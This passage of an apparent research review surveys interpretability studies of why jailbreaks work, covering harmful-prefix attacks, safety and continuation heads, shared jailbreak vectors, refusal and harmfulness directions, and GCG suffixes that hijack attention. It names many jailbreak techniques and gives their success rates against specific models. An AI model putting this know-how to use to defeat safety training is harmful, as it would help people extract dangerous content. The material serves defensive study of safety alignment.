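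*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this possibility, though only with harmful text placed in the answer. When its answer began with 25 harmful tokens, the model still failed 75.3% of the time after further training on ordinary refusals, compared with 3.8% after training like that of Qi and colleagues.

Lyu and colleagues also explain why training concentrates on the opening. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to the model's score for the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, p may be 0.02 in the pretrained model, so the gradient is 0.98. Later in the refusal, if p has risen to 0.95, the gradient is only 0.05 and the model has little left to learn. Their theorem assumes that p comes close to 1, but in the two Llama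 models they measured, it levelled off at around 0.5, where the gradient is still half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why the opening changes most, but not why the rest should hardly change.

Deeper training doesn't remove the weakness completely. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took a Gemma model trained this way and began its answers with 500 harmful tokens. It refused to continue 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model almost never did. Lyu and colleagues found that the model that failed 3.8% of the time after a harmful opening failed 18.4% of the time when the harmful text came in the middle of a refusal. They conclude that the basic problem is the tendency to continue whatever text is already there. If so, shallow training is one result of competing objectives rather than a separate cause of jailbreaks.

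Results from newer training methods suggest that safety training need not be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, at positions 20 to 100, training in stages suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) found a large divergence throughout the answers of a model trained to reason about safety.

Models that reason before they answer may still settle early on whether to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open models that write out their reasoning first. A probe on the activation at the first token of reasoning could predict with 76% to 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse, and the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in other reasoning models the signal for refusal dropped sharply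 at the end of the reasoning, so the opening isn't always the weak point.

### Continuation against refusal, inside the model

If competing objectives cause jailbreaks, some components of a model should push towards continuing the text and others towards refusing. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such components in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It studied one family of jailbreaks, in which the prompt makes it seem that an answer has already begun, which leads the model to continue it.

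They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Using a form of activation patching, they found a small number of heads that strongly affected the model's output under this attack. They then switched these heads off one at a time. If attacks succeeded more often without a head, they called it a safety head, and if attacks succeeded less often, a continuation head. These are the success rates for Llama on three sets of harmful requests:

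| Change to three heads | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Continuation heads off | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Safety heads off | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Random heads off | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads amplified five times | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |

Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by their effect on attacks, so the directions of the second and third rows are expected. The comparison with random heads is more informative, because switching off three heads chosen at random does almost nothing. Amplifying the continuation heads made attacks succeed more often, and the pattern was similar in Qwen.

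Switching off three continuation heads removed only 23% to 30% of the successful attacks, so most still succeeded. Other heads may have taken over their function, as backup components do in the case Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

The safety heads also seem to serve different functions in the two models. When Deng and colleagues asked Llama whether harmful requests were harmful, it answered yes 89.0% of the time with its safety heads on and 51.5% with them off. Switching off Qwen's safety heads did not change its judgments, and Deng and colleagues think those heads control refusal itself. The models therefore share a conflict between two tendencies rather than a particular circuit.

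This is good evidence that such a conflict contributes to one family of jailbreaks in two fairly small models. Deng and colleagues leave optimised suffixes, role play and attacks spread over several messages for later work, and they studied only finished chat models. The competing objectives explanation implies that the continuation heads already play this role after pretraining, before any safety training. Running the same experiment on the pretrained models could check that.

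### How these accounts compare with those for images

Wei and colleagues point out that jailbreaks differ from most adversarial examples. A jailbreak gets the model to use an ability it has rather than make an error, people can usually read it, and one template often works for many requests.

The explanations for jailbreaks also differ in form from those for image attacks. Ilyas and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, began with what training rewards, but they built datasets to test their idea, a test it would have failed if a new network had learned nothing from them. Goodfellow and colleagues had a formula for the most damaging change to an image. Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation provide no such formula, so researchers can't use them to predict which of two prompts will work, or how often. Wei and colleagues did use the two causes to design new attacks that outperformed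 existing ones, which is stronger evidence than using them to classify old attacks. But they could reach GPT-4 and Claude only through a chat interface, and they describe their evidence as indirect. The explanation from Qi and colleagues is closer to those for images because it identifies a measurable quantity and a training change that should alter it, although that quantity describes the model's output and not the computation behind it.

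Safety training can carry over poorly from one language to another. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but 43.9% in languages with little text online, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A harmfulness direction learned from the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others, so the models often represented the harm without refusing. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found instead that requests in such languages connect only weakly to the model's representation of harm in English, though its evidence is correlational. Both findings fit mismatched generalisation, but the first places the failure in acting on a representation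 of harm and the second in the representation itself.

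## Do different jailbreaks act on the same internal direction?

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation describe how training goes wrong, but not what a jailbreak changes inside the trained model. A more specific proposal is that most types of jailbreak, including role play and meaningless suffixes, shift a model's activations in the same direction, away from the pattern that leads to refusal. Researchers test this by measuring the shift and then trying to reverse it.

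### Estimating a direction

To estimate a direction, researchers run a model on two sets of prompts that differ in one property, such as harmful and harmless requests. They record the activation at one layer and one token for each prompt, then subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here H is the set of harmful prompts, B is the set of harmless prompts, and h(x) is the activation for prompt x. Suppose two harmful prompts produce activations of (5, 1) and (3, 3), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 1) and (1, 3). The harmful average is (4, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 0), and scaling that to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0).

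A new request's projection is its position along that direction. For an activation of (3, 4) it is 3, nearer the harmful average of 4 than the harmless average of 1. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. One measure can change without the other. If extra text in the prompt moved the activation to (3, 10), the projection would still be 3, but the cosine would fall to 0.29.

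*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a single direction. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) therefore predicts that the activations of successful jailbreaks should align less closely with this direction. But the direction depends on the layer and token position where researchers look for it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gave each of three base models the same further training four times with different random seeds, then searched for one layer and token position that would give a satisfactory refusal direction in all twelve resulting models. The best candidate passed the selection tests in only five.

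### Vectors from 17 kinds of jailbreak

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) ran the broadest test of a shared direction. They tried 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on seven chat models. Four of the models were fairly easy to jailbreak (Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B), and three Llama models were harder. They did not test requests encoded in Base64 or a similar cipher, or attacks spread over several messages.

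For each type that worked on a model, Ball and colleagues ran the same request with and without the jailbreak. They subtracted one activation from the other at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer, and averaged the differences over 282 requests:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h(x_j) - h(x)\right]$$

A jailbreak vector is the average change in a model's internal activations when a given type of jailbreak is added to a set of requests. In each of the four models that were easier to jailbreak, every pair of these vectors had a positive cosine similarity, and the average for each model was between 0.49 and 0.66.

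Two families of jailbreaks can have a high cosine similarity and still differ substantially. Suppose they shift activations by (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 1), where the first number tracks harm. The dot product of the shifts is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. The families share the harm component, but each also has a component the other lacks, so their mechanisms are not identical. We can't tell from the similarity alone which component makes the jailbreaks work.

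Ball and colleagues therefore reran 20 successful jailbreaks of each type while subtracting a jailbreak vector from the model's activations at every token. In the example, subtracting the first family's vector from the second family's shift leaves (0, −1, 1). This returns the harm signal to its original value, so a model that refuses based on that signal will refuse again, even though part of the shift remains.

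The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded after subtracting the vector, averaged over all the jailbreak types used with each model, including the type the vector was built from. Without subtraction, every figure would be 100%. A dash means Ball and colleagues built no vector of that type for that model.

| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
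|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd rules of style | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Ban on the wording of refusals | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Role play, evil confidant | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| Role play, amoral adviser | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Role play, developer mode | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | – |
| Request among poems | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Request among unrelated tasks | 1.9 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Examples in a data format | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
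| Answer in a data format | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Prescribed opening | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Encyclopedia article with a title | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Encyclopedia article | – | – | – | 8.9 |
| Request split into pieces | 1.2 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Supposedly abbreviated request | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| Answer in another language | – | – | – | 7.1 |
| Optimised suffix for each request | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
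| One suffix for all requests | – | – | – | 1.8 |
| Random vector of the same length | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

Vectors taken from one family of jailbreaks worked well against held-out families. In Vicuna 13B, the vector from the evil-confidant persona stopped every jailbreak of all 13 types, including the optimised suffixes, which look nothing like role play. The vector from suffixes tailored to each request also stopped every jailbreak in the three models that had such a vector. The Llama models gave similar results with fewer jailbreaks. The vectors left at most 5% of them working in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and 9% to 18% in Llama 3.2 3B, while random vectors left between 57% and 85%. Ball and colleagues also tested the reverse. Adding jailbreak vectors made a model answer harmful requests far more often than adding a random vector did.

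The subtraction also damaged the models. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models, and 16 in Qwen, where refusal returned most completely. Qwen's near-perfect refusal score may therefore be partly due to heavy disturbance of the model, although subtracting a random vector of the same length restored refusal much less.

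### Do jailbreaks make a request look harmless?

Ball and colleagues proposed that the shared component is a decrease in how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. To measure this, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words. They then used the difference between the average activations on the two sets of questions as a harmfulness vector.

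Activations at the end of the instruction aligned less closely with this vector when a jailbreak succeeded than when the same kind of request had no jailbreak. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and smallest in MPT. The size of the drop did not predict how often a jailbreak worked. Hiding a request among poems caused one of the largest drops, yet it worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. The evil-confidant persona caused a smaller drop in Qwen but worked on 96% of requests.

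Ball and colleagues measured the fall by cosine similarity, so part of it might be dilution. A jailbreak that adds a persona or a list of rules could lengthen the activation in other directions without changing its projection on the harmfulness vector. For example, if that vector lies along the first axis, moving from (3, 4) to (3, 10) lowers the cosine similarity from 0.6 to about 0.29 but leaves the projection at 3. Comparing projections would show how much of the fall comes from dilution.

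Better evidence comes from an intervention in which Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction with what remained. If jailbreaks work by hiding harm, this should restore much less refusal than subtracting the full vector. The last column below divides the loss of effect by the difference in effect between the full vector and a random one.

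| Model | Success left, full vector | Success left, harmfulness removed | Success left, random vector | Share of effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% | 69% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% | 48% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% | 3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% | 40% |
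| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% | 49% |

The harmfulness component accounts for about 70% of the effect in three models, roughly half or less in three others and almost none in MPT, where the jailbreaks share something else. The published results with harmfulness removed are identical for the last two Llama models, including the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.

However, removing the harmfulness component barely changed the cosine similarity between the jailbreak vectors. In the three-number example, the same removal reduces the similarity from 0.8 to 0. The real vectors behave more as if each shift had a fourth number, such as 4 for the prompt being long and full of instructions. The shifts (−2, 1, 0, 4) and (−2, 0, 1, 4) have a similarity of 0.95, which falls only to 0.94 when the first number is removed. Most of the similarity between jailbreak vectors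 may therefore have little to do with why the jailbreaks succeed.

It is also unclear whether the harmfulness vector tracks harm or refusal. To validate it, Ball and colleagues added it to a model's activations, which made the model refuse harmless questions, but adding a refusal direction would do the same. If the vector is partly a refusal direction, removing it from a jailbreak vector would make that vector less able to restore refusal, whatever had caused the jailbreak. Because activations near the end of an instruction can encode the decision to refuse, they also built a second harmfulness vector from averages over the whole instruction. Jailbreaks lowered the similarity to this vector too, but by less in every model except MPT. This is some evidence that jailbreaks make requests look less harmful, but it also suggests that part of the fall in similarity to the first vector was a change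 in the decision to refuse.

### Components that agree and components that refuse

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, looked for a common pattern in the components that produce the answer. They tested seven attack methods on three Llama and two Vicuna models. To find the relevant components, they calculated how much each one favours a word that begins a refusal over a word that begins an agreeable answer:

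$$\text{refusal score} = F_c(x) \cdot (u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{agree}})$$

F_c(x) is what component c adds to the activation, and the two u's are the vectors the model uses to score the two words. A few attention heads made notably large contributions. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement.

He and colleagues report that jailbreaks generally strengthen the components linked to agreement and weaken those linked to refusal. Their measurements for two of the models are less uniform. In the table, a value of 1 means activity equal to the head's level on harmless requests for the agreement head, and on harmful requests for the refusal head.

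| Prompt | Llama-2-7B, agreeing | Llama-2-7B, refusing | Vicuna-7B, agreeing | Vicuna-7B, refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Harmful request, no jailbreak | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| ReNeLLM (request nested in a task) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
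| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| CodeChameleon (request as code) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GPTFuzz (altered templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

All seven attacks shift the balance from refusing toward agreeing, but not all in the same way. In Llama-2-7B, suffixes and rewriting strengthen agreement and leave the refusing head at full activity. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz weaken refusal and barely affect the agreeing head. The other three attacks both strengthen agreement and weaken refusal. The same attack can also work differently in different models. For example, ReNeLLM cuts the refusing head's activity to 0.38 in Llama-2-7B but leaves it at 1.00 in Vicuna-7B.

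The timing of the refusing head's activity also varies between jailbreaks. In one AutoDAN example, Llama-2-7B's refusing head was strongly active at first and the model began with a refusal, but then the activity faded and the model answered. In a DeepInception example, the head was never strongly active.

He and colleagues also trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them to jailbreaks. The probes classified most jailbreaks as harmless in roughly the first ten layers. In Llama-2-7B, however, the probes approached 99% accuracy only from about the tenth layer on, so the attacks look most alike where the probes are least reliable. In the last ten or so layers, the probes still classified ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception prompts as harmless, but classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful, so a jailbreak can apparently succeed without making the request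 look harmless in every layer.

Prompts that scored as more harmless on the probes also tended to shift the heads further towards agreement, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. But both measurements may reflect the answer the model is about to give. When He and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words, two of the three kinds of probe gave "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other, which begin answers rather than describe requests. He and colleagues acknowledge that a probe's accuracy is not evidence of a cause. The refusal score isn't either, because it measures what a head adds to the output without switching the head off. Deng and colleagues did switch such heads off, but for only one family of jailbreaks.

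### Neurons that change sides

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBreak*, extended the search to single neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They built a visual tool that security researchers used to study five kinds of attack. The tool measures how far each neuron pushes the activation along a harmfulness direction. "Harmful" here describes the attack's outcome, so successful jailbreaks drift towards the harmful side and failed ones towards the benign side. The two groups separate in the middle layers.

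One of the researchers compared successful attacks with failed ones and found what they called reversal neurons, which pushed towards the benign side in failed attacks and towards the harmful side in successful ones. Both groups were jailbreak attempts, so differences in length and style affect this comparison less than one between jailbreaks and plain requests. But the researcher had picked groups that lay far apart along the harmfulness direction. The neurons' pushes add up to part of that distance, so some neurons' pushes had to differ between the groups.

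Switching off the benign-side neurons in every layer lowered the share of attacks that the model resisted from 0.6 to 0.2. Switching off the harmful-side neurons also lowered the share, to 0.5, rather than raising it as might be expected. This was apparently because some of these neurons support protective neurons in later layers. A neuron's push along the direction is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect on the model's safety.

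The researchers also tested whether different attacks depend on the same neurons. When they disabled safety neurons identified with AutoDAN attacks, the model's resistance to human-written jailbreaks and GPTFuzz weakened much more than its resistance to TAP. AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and the human-written jailbreaks put a template in front of the original request, whereas TAP rewrites the request. This suggests that the template attacks share one mechanism and that rewriting uses at least a partly different one, but the evidence is a single case study of one model.

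### Prompt style, or a shared last step?

Every successful jailbreak makes the model refuse less, so measurements taken close enough to the output will show all jailbreaks lowering some refusal signal. This shared effect is therefore weak evidence that they have a common cause. Ball and colleagues reduced this problem by taking their vectors from a middle layer before the model had written anything, but they did not remove it. Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal from the first token of a model's reasoning, so the decision may already be present when the vectors are taken.

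Restoring refusal has the same weakness. Suppose a model refuses whenever two numbers in its activation add up to more than 2, and a plain harmful request gives (3, 1). One jailbreak lowers the first number by 3 and another lowers the second by 3. Either one brings the total down to 1, so both succeed. Their vectors, (−3, 0) and (0, −3), have a cosine similarity of zero. Yet subtracting the first vector from the second jailbreak's activation of (3, −2) gives (6, −2), which adds up to 4, so the model refuses. A vector from one jailbreak can stop another by offsetting its effect, even if the two share no mechanism except the final sum.

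Ball and colleagues also tested some other explanations. Random vectors of the same size were not enough to reproduce the effect, though they did stop 29% to 43% of jailbreaks in the four easier models, sometimes by making the answer miss the question. In Qwen, repeating the subtraction with more random sampling of the answers changed little, but the vectors worked much less well in early and late layers. Activations in language models also tend to point in roughly similar directions whatever the prompt, which could make any two vectors look alike. To check this, Ball and colleagues built one vector from happy and sad statements and another from harmful requests in Italian and English. The jailbreak vectors were more similar to each other than to either of these, though the difference was less clear in MPT.

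The Italian vector is the more informative of the two because translating a request into Italian changes every word but rarely works as a jailbreak, succeeding on 0.6% of requests to Qwen and 4% to Vicuna 13B. Its lower similarity to the jailbreak vectors therefore suggests that they share more than the effect of departing from a plain English question. But an Italian question is about as short as its English original, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of long prompts full of instructions.

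None of these controls holds the length and style of the prompt constant, but the collection contains prompts that could. One jailbreak forbids the usual wording of a refusal and works on 84% of requests to Vicuna 13B. Another prompt of about the same length and layout permits that wording and works on only 5%. If a vector from the second prompt restored refusal just as well, style would probably be the explanation. If it did much worse, the shared component would be related to what makes jailbreaks effective. Wrapping harmless requests in the same jailbreaks would provide a second check.

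Ball and colleagues' harmfulness vector may mix harm and refusal, which more recent work separates. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) covers attacks spread over several messages, which neither Ball and colleagues nor He and colleagues studied. It found only a weak cosine similarity between harmfulness directions and directions that separate successful from failed attacks. Harmful and harmless requests also remained easier to tell apart along directions measured at the end of the instruction than along those measured just after it, where refusal is easier to detect.

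*HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It hypothesizes that some successful jailbreaks exploit this gap by suppressing the refusal signal, whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, restoring the harm signal would do little against a jailbreak that never removed it.

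## What does a single direction fail to explain?

If all jailbreaks share an internal cause, a probe trained on some types of jailbreak should detect that cause in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* and found that their probes often failed on new types. They concluded that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms, although vectors taken from one type can stop other types.

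### Probes for 35 attack methods

Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, for a total of 10,800 attempts, which apparently includes the 300 plain requests. They tested five open models and used another language model to judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. The most effective method worked on 14% of requests to Llama 3.2 3B, but on more than 90% of requests to Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training.

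They then trained three kinds of probe to predict, from the activation at the prompt's last token, whether an attempt would succeed. The linear probe learned one direction. The other two, an MLP with eight hidden units and a small transformer, could also learn curved boundaries. On new prompts made with methods seen in training, probes that averaged activations over all layers were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% of the time in the other two.

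For the held-out test, the researchers trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Probe | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47% | 62% | 64% | 79% | 41% |
| Transformer | 61% | 56% | 62% | 76% | 48% |
| MLP | 52% | 55% | 55% | 74% | 51% |

Results varied widely around the averages. The linear probes scored above 80% in about a third of the tests on the two Llama models, but never did on Qwen. Kirch and colleagues reason that if all successful jailbreaks shared a signature, the probes would have detected the tenth method.

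They also tested whether what the probes detected affects behaviour. For 100 plain harmful requests, they changed the activations in a middle layer so that a probe would predict either success or failure. Without any change, the five models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average.

| Probe guiding the change | Compliance, pushed towards success | Compliance, pushed towards failure |
|---|---|---|
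| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Transformer | 24.4% | 12.8% |
| MLP | 41.0% | 4.8% |

Kirch and colleagues infer from the MLP's larger effects that the relevant features are nonlinear. But the transformer probe is nonlinear too, and it raised compliance less than the linear probe did. The MLP method also adjusts each activation over repeated steps, while the linear method adds one fixed vector, so some of the MLP's advantage may come from that flexibility rather than from nonlinear features.

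The MLP result also fits poorly with the idea of separate mechanisms. The 100 test requests contained no jailbreak, yet shifting the MLP's learned features in one direction nearly doubled compliance, and shifting them in the other cut it by about three quarters. If the MLP had learned only features specific to certain attack methods, shifting them should have had little effect on these plain requests.

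### Why a probe might not transfer

A probe can predict whether an attack succeeds without detecting why it succeeds. Suppose one persona attack works on 80% of requests and one cipher attack works on 20%. A probe that detects only the attack method can predict success for every persona prompt and failure for every cipher prompt, and it will be right 80% of the time. It would have no basis for predicting whether a third method succeeds, even if all three methods worked by weakening the same harm signal.

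Probes for a related task learn surface traits. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in seven models. The probes were at least 98% accurate on requests from the datasets used in training, but recognised only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar sets. A classifier that counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the familiar data.

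Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% after the researchers paraphrased these requests, so the probes had been relying heavily on phrasing. Although these probes predicted harm rather than whether a jailbreak would succeed, the results show how a probe can fail on new data for reasons unrelated to the model's mechanism.

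The way Kirch and colleagues scored their held-out tests may add to the problem. Each test had 300 attempts, the total for one method, so the tests may have included every attempt without balancing successes and failures. If so, a probe that always predicted failure would have scored at least 86% on Llama 3.2 3B, because no method worked on more than 14% of requests to that model. The actual probes averaged 55% to 64%, which would mean they predicted success far too often.

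A probe can wrongly predict that every attempt with an unfamiliar method will succeed and still have found something general. Suppose it predicts success for any score above zero, and that failed attempts score −1 and successful ones 1. If an unfamiliar method adds 2 to every score, the failures move to 1 and the successes to 3. The probe now predicts success every time, although it still ranks successes above failures. Measuring the ranking within each method would avoid this problem.

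Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there might be a universal feature their probes could not detect, so poor transfer is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. Measuring what each kind of jailbreak changes inside a model is more informative.

### Hiding the harm or blocking the refusal

A model could recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that a chat model reads before it answers.

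Zhao and colleagues used plain requests, some of which the model had handled wrongly. At the end of the instruction, the model represented harmful requests it accepted similarly to harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, it represented them similarly to harmless requests it accepted. The representations were therefore grouped by harmfulness at the earlier token and by the model's decision at the later one. They took a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one.

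Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so to tell them apart, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which a direction that only promoted refusal would not do. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", but this result is less informative, because a direction that promotes refusal might favour the word "No" however the model judges the request.

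Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was generally low during jailbreaks, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. *HARC* found a clearer division among three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. A persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal, while PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, did the reverse. Putting the request into code suppressed both signals. The pattern was similar in Qwen-2.5-7B.

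The PAIR prompts succeeded while the refusal direction was active, which is hard to explain if a jailbreak has to suppress that direction. A different layer or token may determine the outcome. *HARC* also measured the harm and refusal signals during the first 32 tokens of the answer. Both had returned strongly for the persona and for PAIR, and more weakly for code, but by then the models were already answering.

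Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, and put both into the same role play. Subtracting one average activation from the other then removes most of the effect of the role play's length and style. They compared this difference, δ, with the difference r for the same requests without role play:

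$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

If r is (4, 0) and δ is (1, 2), ρ is 4/16, so a quarter of the original signal remains in the direction of r. Across three model families, successful role play left the signal strong at the request but weakened it at the start of the answer. The signal there was also weaker than when the model refused despite the role play. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the change at the start of the answer, refusal returned.

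They also tested the persona, the scenario and the closing instructions in all eight combinations. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when the others were present. A single vector for "persona" therefore cannot describe the persona's effect in every prompt.

### How one family of suffixes takes over attention

Optimised suffixes seem to interrupt the signal differently. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studies suffixes made by GCG, a standard search method. Most of the analysis uses a small Gemma model, with 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful requests.

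The first experiment blocked attention between parts of the text, one path at a time. Blocking the path from the suffix to the markers just before the answer consistently made successful jailbreaks fail. The reverse experiment copied the attention output at those markers from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The path is therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for this family of attacks to succeed.

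To measure how much of the information comes from the suffix, let Y be the total attention output at the last marker and s the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

$$D = \frac{s \cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}$$

Suppose Y is (4, 0), with (3, 1) coming from the suffix and (1, −1) from the request. The suffix's dominance is then 12/16, or 0.75, and the request's is 0.25. In tests on 30 harmful requests, the request contributed very little, and GCG suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant as the other kinds of suffix, including random text, style instructions and a handwritten jailbreak.

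This dominance may explain why measurements before the answer show a weak harm signal after a GCG suffix, because little information from the request reaches that point. But handwritten jailbreaks can succeed without such extreme dominance, so jailbreaks in general don't require it.

### More than one refusal direction

Refusal may also have several parts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for directions that control refusal, instead of subtracting average activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five dimensions in which every direction affected refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations of several perpendicular directions with non-negative weights.

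Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Suppose an activation is (3, 2), and a later layer adds half of the first number to the second, giving (3, 3.5). Setting the first number to zero before that layer gives (0, 2) instead, so the second number falls from 3.5 to 2. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where removing any one left the strength of the others unchanged in every layer. They found several that each affected refusal. In one small Gemma model, removing more of them together weakened refusal further.

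They conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. But one mechanism with several inputs could give the same results, like the model in the earlier example that refuses whenever two numbers add up to more than 2. Raising either number, or both in any proportion, promotes refusal, so the directions that promote refusal form a two-dimensional cone. Each number can vary independently, and lowering both has a larger effect than lowering one, even though a single sum determines whether the model refuses.

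Finding a direction by search also does not show that jailbreaks use it. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues produced suffixes that weakened one of the independent directions, and 36% of attempts with them succeeded. But the search for suffixes also favoured those that made an agreeable answer more likely, and they may have succeeded for that reason instead. The researchers add that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

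*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the single-direction account, separates whether a model refuses from how it refuses. It estimated directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped only partly. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse more requests of every kind, harmful or not. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction, from moral objections to short statements of confusion.

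The directions have similar effects partly because the interventions are strong. At the strengths reported for Gemma, every direction produced refusal rates of at least 92% on both harmful and harmless requests, which leaves little room for differences between directions. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen, where refusal rates stayed at about 50%.

Removing the safety direction revealed more of the differences, since the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, and found a small set common to all categories and a larger set specific to a few. In the same Gemma model, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that removing features tied to one category mainly reduced refusals in that category.

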